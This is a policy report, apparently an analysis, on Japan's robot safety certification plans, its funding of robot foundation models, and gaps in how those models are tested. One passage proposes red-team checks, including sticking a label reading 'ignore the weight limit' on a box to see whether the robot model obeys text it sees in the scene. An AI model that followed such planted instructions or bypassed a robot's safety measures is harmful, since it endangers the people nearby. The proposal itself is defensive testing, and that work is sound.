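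The EU's AI Act also originally classed AI that performs a safety function in a machine as high-risk if the machine needs an outside assessment. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its duties for high-risk AI, so a Japanese robot maker has to comply with the Machinery Regulation first.

| Question | Japan's planned scheme | EU Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Must a maker take part? | Not by law, but it may lose access to subsidies | Yes, to sell in the EU |
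| Who checks the robot? | Not decided | Usually the maker; an independent body for some AI safety functions |
| What happens after an update? | Not decided | An unplanned change that increases risk can require a new assessment |
| What if the robot is dangerous? | It could presumably lose its certificate | Authorities can order it off the market |

Japan and the EU accept some of each other's product assessments, but their agreement doesn't cover machinery, so a Japanese certificate can't replace the European procedure. The certificate would help exporters most if the same tests produced evidence for both. Because Japanese makers ship most of their robots abroad, shared testing should probably take priority over a distinctive national label. At the March meeting, study group member Mori argued that influence over international standards would affect competitiveness as much as technology and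 cost.

Evidence that a robot is safe won't be enough to sell it in every market. The US Federal Communications Commission is banning imports of new foreign-made humanoids, according to Japan Today's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*. China is the target, but a ban on all foreign-made models would also keep out even a safe Japanese humanoid unless the commission made an exception.

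### Should the ministry that promotes robots design their safety scheme?

METI leads the effort to build up Japan's robot industry and also pays for much of the work on robot safety. Takuya Watanabe, head of METI's office for promoting the AI industry, was part of the secretariat at a January 2026 meeting of officials on the strategy. METI's safety project plan from the same month lists him as the ministry's contact for both J-AISI's part and AIST's. METI wrote in that plan that it needed to reduce concern about AI risks so that more industries would use AI. A lenient certificate could reduce that concern without reducing the risks.

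Japan has had a serious problem with this kind of arrangement before. Until 2012, its nuclear safety agency was part of METI, which also promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster, the government moved nuclear regulation to a new, more independent authority. A robot can't cause an accident on that scale, but officials who are judged by how many robots they bring into use would have a similar reason to overlook evidence of safety problems.

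The attendance lists for the liaison conference's March and May meetings add to the concern. MHLW sent officials responsible for medicine and care, but nobody from the bureau that enforces workplace safety, and the Consumer Affairs Agency isn't listed. The bureau and the agency can still contribute in other ways, and the roadmap relies on MHLW's panel for workplace rules.

Certification could also become a way to protect Japanese companies. In February the study group's chair, Harada, warned that cheap foreign robots might flood the market and called for measures to protect the domestic industry, including on software security. The Cabinet Office has begun work on checking foreign AI robots for back doors, hidden ways to take control. The safety concern is legitimate, since someone could use a back door to spy on a care home or move a robot. But a Japanese robot with poorly secured remote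 access is dangerous too, so a fair scheme would test both foreign and domestic robots.

METI's defenders can reply that it has a strong interest in strict standards because buyers won't adopt robots they don't trust. Serizawa's request for certification supports this. A warehouse manager who sees a robot arm throw a crate won't order more, and a widely reported death could set back the whole industry. METI also has technical staff and industry contacts that a new safety body would lack.

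The reply is most convincing for dangers that buyers can see and that would cost them money. A warehouse loses money when a robot arm breaks goods or injures an employee. It has less reason to worry about visitors, and a delivery company may worry less about injuring a pedestrian than about delivering a parcel late. Buyers also can't easily tell a strict certificate from a lenient one. If a bad grip causes one serious injury in 100,000 robot-years, almost no customer will notice the difference, but ten million robots would cause about 100 such injuries a year.

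METI could keep paying for research and test sites while a separate body decided which robots to certify. That body would need representatives of workers, care home residents and pedestrians as well as robot makers. It should publish the tests, the reasons for withdrawing certificates and the accidents involving certified robots. JQA, which belongs to J-AISI's robotics group, has useful experience with ISO 13482, but a company that helps write the requirements and then sells assessments has a financial interest in how much testing is required.

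The liaison conference will review progress on the roadmap every year, and the ministries plan to track the number of robots in each field. They have set no target for injuries or near misses.

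## What is expected of developers of robot foundation models

A company that develops a robot foundation model in Japan doesn't need a licence or a safety test result to release it. Under voluntary guidelines, the developer should check its data and model and explain the model's limits. The binding safety rules mostly apply later, to the companies that build robots with the model or use those robots. The government is funding several of these models, so it could set safety conditions by contract. But in a 24-billion-yen call for proposals in 2026, it asked for far more detail on data security than on physical safety.

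### The models Japan is paying for

The AI Robot Association (AIRoA), founded in December 2024, is developing a robot foundation model under a NEDO contract. The project runs from October 2025 to August 2029 (Yokoi, 2025, *Development and promotion of AI-powered collaborative robots in Japan*). Participants include Mitsubishi Electric, the builders Shimizu and Daiwa House, the robot company Telexistence, AIST and three universities. According to a job advertisement for AIRoA, the association hoped to receive a total of 20.5 billion yen from NEDO by 2029. The AI Robotics Strategy sets a target of around June 2027 for releasing a beta version that anyone can download.

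Data for robot foundation models is scarce because someone usually has to operate a real robot to produce it. Yukiyasu Domae of AIST put the shortfall, relative to the text and images available online, at about 100,000 years of robot data. In an earlier plan, AIRoA proposed collecting 100,000 hours of data with at least 35 robots of a standard type. With 35 robots, each would have to work about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of eight-hour working days.

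In a July 2026 talk at AIST, Hanai (2026) compared this with foreign projects. He listed 10,000 hours for π0, a vision-language-action (VLA) model from the American company Physical Intelligence, 100,000 for AIRoA, 200,000 for Ambi's PRIME-1 and 270,000 for Generalist AI. AIRoA's figure matches its target, so it may be a planned total. On its recruitment page, *AI Robot Association Careers*, AIRoA describes a larger goal of one million hours from humanoids.

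More data should help a model deal with unfamiliar objects, but the number of hours is a poor measure of safety. A hundred thousand hours of smooth demonstrations might include no examples of what to do when a glass breaks.

AIRoA has shown that developers can quickly adapt someone else's model. At a robotics conference in South Korea in 2025, it demonstrated π0 after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose). The data came from Tokyo, but the robot opened a microwave oven in South Korea without any training there. Yokoi presented this as evidence of some ability to generalise. However, this was one demonstration of one task, and a robot that can open a microwave in a new room may not notice hazards such as a child's fingers in the door.

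AIRoA wants users to help improve its models. Its slides for the agriculture ministry, *畜産におけるEmbodied AIの活用可能性* (2026), describe a plan for companies that use its models and data to send back at least a set amount of new data. AIRoA, Toyota and AIST have also released a common data-collection interface. In another project, AIRoA plans to put robots in at least 35 homes and retrain its models with the recordings and the residents' feedback. That plan includes safety management, remote operation and repairs.

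The government is spending much more on a model that could underlie many others. In June 2026, METI announced 387.3 billion yen for a project led by Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank and others (Jiji Press, *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*, 2026). Noetra's multimodal model is meant to be widely available to Japanese companies. The ministries behind the robotics strategy want developers to use a domestic model of this kind for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. If Noetra's model consistently mistook clear plastic for empty space, robot models trained on its outputs could learn the same mistake.

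METI also supports robot models through GENIAC, its programme for generative AI. METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026) announced two robotics projects in May, and NEDO opened a larger call for proposals four days later.

### The conditions attached to GENIAC money

NEDO's application guidelines, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）（補助）【GX】」の公募要領* (2026), set out the rules for the larger call. The call offered about 24 billion yen in total, covering half of a large company's costs and two-thirds of a smaller one's. Projects normally last a year, but some can last three if they pass a review after the first year.

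The funding is for models that directly control a machine. These include vision-language-action models (VLAs) and models that recognise a robot's surroundings, generate its movements, or predict how a scene will change. Every project must include a trial in the setting where the robot is meant to work, with a partner that can decide whether to adopt it. Developers therefore have to show that their model is useful on a real robot, not just that it does well on a laboratory benchmark.

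None of NEDO's selection criteria concerns physical safety. Applicants must respect intellectual property and protect data if they use foreign robots. The judges then score originality, performance targets, feasibility, experience, openness and plans for adoption. Companies can earn extra points if they promise to raise wages or are officially recognized as good employers of women, parents or young people.

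METI gives more detailed advice on data security than on safety. In a briefing for applicants, its officials suggested inspecting foreign robots' circuit boards for undeclared wireless parts, scanning for hidden radio signals, and scrapping any robot that the company can't repair itself. In its outline of the results that companies might share with AIRoA, METI lists safety, along with speed and accuracy, as a measure of how well a robot does each task. METI doesn't explain how to measure safety.

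Workplace law protects the employees who take part in the trials. Officials may have thought this law would cover the trials, but it doesn't produce evidence about the model that a later user could check. NEDO could ask for this evidence at the one-year review, when it already has the power to stop a project.

A committee of five assessed the proposals on 27 July 2026, four days after J-AISI published its robotics safety guide. According to NEDO's membership list, the members came from AIST, Nvidia, AIRoA, PwC Consulting and Osaka University, and none represented J-AISI or MHLW. AIRoA's head could judge whether a project's results would be useful to other developers, but his association will also receive those results.

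### What developers publish about safety

The winning companies mostly describe their goals as success rates. According to NEDO's project summaries, the start-up Atom aims for its humanoid to complete 90% of tasks in conditions it has trained for and 75% in new surroundings by September 2029. FastLabel aims for a 90% success rate on each inspection task in a power station.

These figures don't measure what happens when a task fails. MW, which is developing a household robot, also aims for a 90% success rate on five chores. If the robot attempted 20 chores a day at that rate, it would fail at two. Leaving a sock on the floor would be harmless, but dropping a knife could hurt someone. MW's main protection is the robot's design. The robot hangs from ceiling rails and is meant to work in places and at times when nobody is there.

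SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company, has the most detailed safety feature among these projects. Its VLA will pack goods and handle cables on production lines. During reinforcement learning, the developers train a value function, which estimates how likely the robot's current course is to succeed. They plan to reuse this estimate as a warning, so that if it falls, the robot stops and a remote operator can take over. The company wants the model alone to complete at least 80% of tasks and the whole system at least 95%. If the model completes exactly 80%, the warning and the operator must together rescue at least three-quarters of the tasks that would otherwise fail.

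Both figures are useful to a buyer, because a factory that bought the model without the remote service might get 80% while expecting 95%. Neither figure measures injuries, though, and SB Intuitions is mainly trying to avoid stopped production lines and damaged equipment.

Preferred Networks and its robotics affiliate are working on a model that identifies dangerous places from images and depth measurements and keeps a robot out of them. They also want AI and ordinary staff to do at least 90% of the work of setting up maps and driving limits. This would make robots cheaper to install, but it would remove a specialist who might have noticed a hazard such as an unguarded staircase.

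Foreign suppliers vary in what they publish. Physical Intelligence released π0 in February 2025 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters. The company warned that it had developed the model for its own robots and that attempts to adapt it to others might fail. A robot maker can't use that warning to set a safe load. In March 2025, Google DeepMind released a safety test called ASIMOV alongside its Gemini Robotics models. The test is meant to check whether a model recognises dangerous actions, and some of its scenarios are based on hospital injury reports.

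AIRoA could fill part of the gap for Japanese users. Yokoi lists "assessing and publishing AI robot safety evaluations" among AIRoA's main activities, but his slides don't give a method or a date. AIRoA would also be evaluating robots that run on its own model, so outside researchers should be able to repeat its tests.

### J-AISI's general guide and robots

J-AISI's general guide to evaluating AI safety contains the clearest Japanese request to test a model separately. Version 1.20, from 7 July 2026, defines an AI agent system as at least one large language model with surrounding software that plans and acts autonomously and may affect the physical world.

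J-AISI classifies agents by how independently they act and by what they can affect. The least powerful only retrieve information, while others can change things in computer systems, such as by sending an email. Agents at the highest level can operate physical equipment, including robots, without human help. J-AISI warns that the effects may be irreversible. For example, a robot that crushes a parcel can't undo the damage.

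For agents that control equipment, J-AISI recommends checking that the equipment has safety measures, that the agent can't bypass them, and that a person can stop it. These checks are consistent with the usual advice to keep a robot's safety-related system separate from its AI.

J-AISI also suggests that the model's developer check the training data and then the model, and that the company building the model into a product check the whole system. Both should repeat their evaluations. J-AISI recommends involving experts who didn't work on the system, and regards outside evaluators as a useful addition.

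Several checks for models that process images would suit a VLA. A tester could blur the camera image, hide part of an object, or place written instructions in the scene to see whether the model follows them. For the warehouse arm, the tester might photograph a packer half hidden behind a carton, or stick a label that reads "ignore the weight limit" on a box.

The guide still covers robot models only partly. Many VLAs contain a language model, so they plausibly fit J-AISI's definition, but a model that turns video directly into movement may not. J-AISI also designed most of the checks for text and images. A tester can look for an insult in a chatbot's answer, but a VLA may output a list of joint positions, and whether they are dangerous depends on the robot and who is standing nearby. J-AISI doesn't set pass marks. Its robotics guide does cover movement but leaves VLAs to a later edition.

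J-AISI's division of work fits the robotics strategy's emphasis on whole-system safety. But the planned link between certificates and subsidies would reward evidence about finished robots, and developers have no comparable incentive to test their models.

### One model in a warehouse and a hospital

A hypothetical example shows the limits of what is expected of developers. A developer trains a vision-language-action (VLA) model on data from homes and shops and releases the weights. A Japanese robot maker fine-tunes it for a wheeled, one-armed robot that moves boxes in a warehouse. A year later, the maker sells the same robot to a hospital to fetch linen and supplies. The maker then installs the developer's new version of the model over the internet.

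| Stage | Binding rules | Voluntary expectations | What nobody has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer must protect employees who work near its robots | The developer checks its data and model | Show the results to an authority |
| Release | The developer must cooperate with government measures, but faces no penalty | The developer explains the intended uses and limits | Test the model on a robot first |
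| Fine-tuning and use in the warehouse | The operator must protect its workers; the maker is liable if a defective robot hurts someone | The maker and integrator follow ISO 10218 and test the robot for its new job | Check which of the model's other abilities have changed |
| Use in the hospital | The hospital must protect its staff; the maker is still liable for defects | The maker follows ISO 13482 for service robots | Have the model assessed again for use near patients |
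| Remote update | The hospital must still protect its staff | The developer explains the changes; the maker manages them and evaluates the robot again | Repeat the hospital tests before installation |

The binding rules during training concern the developer's own staff. If a robot hits someone who is recording demonstrations in Japan, labour inspectors can investigate, but they have no reason to ask whether the recordings will train the model to swing boxes close to people's heads.

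A developer loses much of its control over a model when it releases the weights. It may not know who has downloaded them, and it can't take them back. If it later finds that the model ignores people lying on the floor, it can publish a warning, but the warning only works if the robot maker sees it. AIRoA's plan to have users send back data could help, because the same channel could carry users' reports of dangerous behaviour and the developer's warnings.

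The robot maker may need little data to change the model. Domae described a robot foundation model that his team at AIST had fine-tuned with 1,100 recorded attempts, or about six hours of data. That was enough to build a system that followed spoken or written instructions. A small company could fine-tune a model to handle boxes in the same way, but training on a narrow task can weaken a model's other skills. After training on six hours of data about sealed cartons, the model might handle cups less gently, and the warehouse's tests wouldn't reveal this.

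A robot that has learned to move loose objects out of its way in a warehouse might grip a metal pole in an aisle and pull it aside. In a hospital corridor, the pole may be a drip stand connected to a patient. The robot could pull out the drip even if it moved slowly, stayed within its force limits and kept its distance from the patient's body.

Workplace law requires the hospital to protect its nurses, but it doesn't cover patients because they aren't employees. The main standard for industrial robots excludes healthcare robots, and medical device law probably wouldn't apply to a machine that only carries supplies. The patient could claim compensation after the accident. A careful maker or hospital would have tested the robot with drip stands beforehand, but no Japanese rule specifically requires this test.

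Suppose the hospital does run the test and the robot passes. The developer then releases a version that is better at clearing obstacles, and the maker installs it overnight. Under the AI Guidelines for Business, the developer should explain the change. If the developer writes only "improved navigation in cluttered spaces", the maker and the hospital have little reason to consider whether the robot now behaves differently around drip stands.

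### What evaluators say is missing

The physical AI group at AIST's August 2026 workshop had already complained that household and care robots lack a proper list of hazards and that benchmarks test only one task at a time. The group also made proposals that would help with a case like the drip stand.

One approach is to start with a catalogue of activities. BEHAVIOR, a benchmark from Stanford University, describes 1,000 household activities, and the group suggested linking each to the ways it can go wrong. For care homes and hospitals, somebody would have to add activities involving patients, because existing household benchmarks leave out interaction with people and animals. The group also pointed to hospitals' own records of incidents and responses as a model. A hospital's records of drips pulled out by cleaning trolleys, for example, would provide a useful test for a robot.

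The group wants testers to include tasks that overlap in time, such as boiling pasta while heating the sauce. A robot that does each task well separately may let the sauce burn when it does both at once. The group also wants testers to check whether a robot notices that its plan isn't working and can think of another. It recommends training robots on examples of mistakes and of how to respond to accidents, as well as on successful demonstrations.

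How good a robot has to be depends partly on who will be near it. The group distinguished places with no people, places with qualified staff, and places open to the public. A factory can keep untrained people away from a robot, but a maker can't rely on a family to do the same with children. The group thought a system that was right only 75% of the time could be usable in some settings if its makers had written down the basis for its judgements, and unusable if they hadn't. A supervisor could use that record to decide which judgements to check, though the system's errors could still cause harm.

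The group credited the SafeVLA-Bench benchmark with drawing attention to tasks that a robot completes unsafely. For example, if a robot completes 90 of 100 test deliveries, but in 18 of those 90 it brushes against someone or carries an open bottle over a keyboard, its usual success rate is 90% but its safe success rate is only 72%. Another model that completed 80 deliveries, all safely, would score lower on an ordinary benchmark but be the better choice for a hospital.

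Training can reduce such behaviour. In *SafeVLA* (2025), researchers at Peking University and elsewhere trained a VLA to avoid dangerous actions in simulated homes. They cut its score for safety violations by about 84% compared with the best earlier method, without reducing its success at the tasks. But the model could learn to avoid only the dangers the researchers had included in the simulation.

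### Whether to test the model or the finished robot

One argument for testing only the finished robot is that a model's command is only as dangerous as the machine that carries it out. "Move forward 20 centimetres" is harmless in a light plastic arm but could kill someone in a large industrial one. Testing the model at release also can't cover every future use, and fine-tuning may change whatever the test measured. The company that knows the site can measure the robot's actual speed, load and stopping distance, and Japanese law already gives the employer a reason to care about the result.

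AIRoA and the GENIAC companies are trying to catch up with much richer American and Chinese developers. A long approval process could delay them without affecting developers that publish their weights from abroad. A weak test could even do harm if robot makers skipped their own checks because a model had passed it.

These are good reasons not to rely on a model test alone, but they don't justify having no test. If 50 companies adapt the same VLA, all 50 products may inherit a tendency to overlook people on the floor, and each company would have to discover it separately. The developer can find it once, before release, and correct it in training. A small integrator with six hours of data can do little except add another sensor, which wouldn't have prevented the drip stand accident.

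Tests of finished robots can also hide a model's weaknesses. SB Intuitions' planned system would look equally good in a final test whether its model had improved or its remote operators had worked harder. If the operators had been making up for a weak model, a customer who later reduced their number would discover the weakness during production.

The developer could sensibly test the model for behaviour that is likely to carry over from one robot to another, while the robot maker and integrator test force, speed, grip and the particular site. The developer could use simulation and one or two standard robots to check whether the model detects partly hidden people, refuses plainly dangerous requests, stops when it is uncertain, and ignores instructions written on objects. The developer would repeat all these tests for each major update, and the robot maker and integrator would repeat a short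 version after fine-tuning.

NEDO could make a published safety report a condition of further funding, which wouldn't require a new law. AIRoA could release its first report with the beta in June 2027. The report should include the failed tests, the robots AIRoA used and the situations it didn't test, so that a company planning to use the model in a hospital would know which tests it still had to do.
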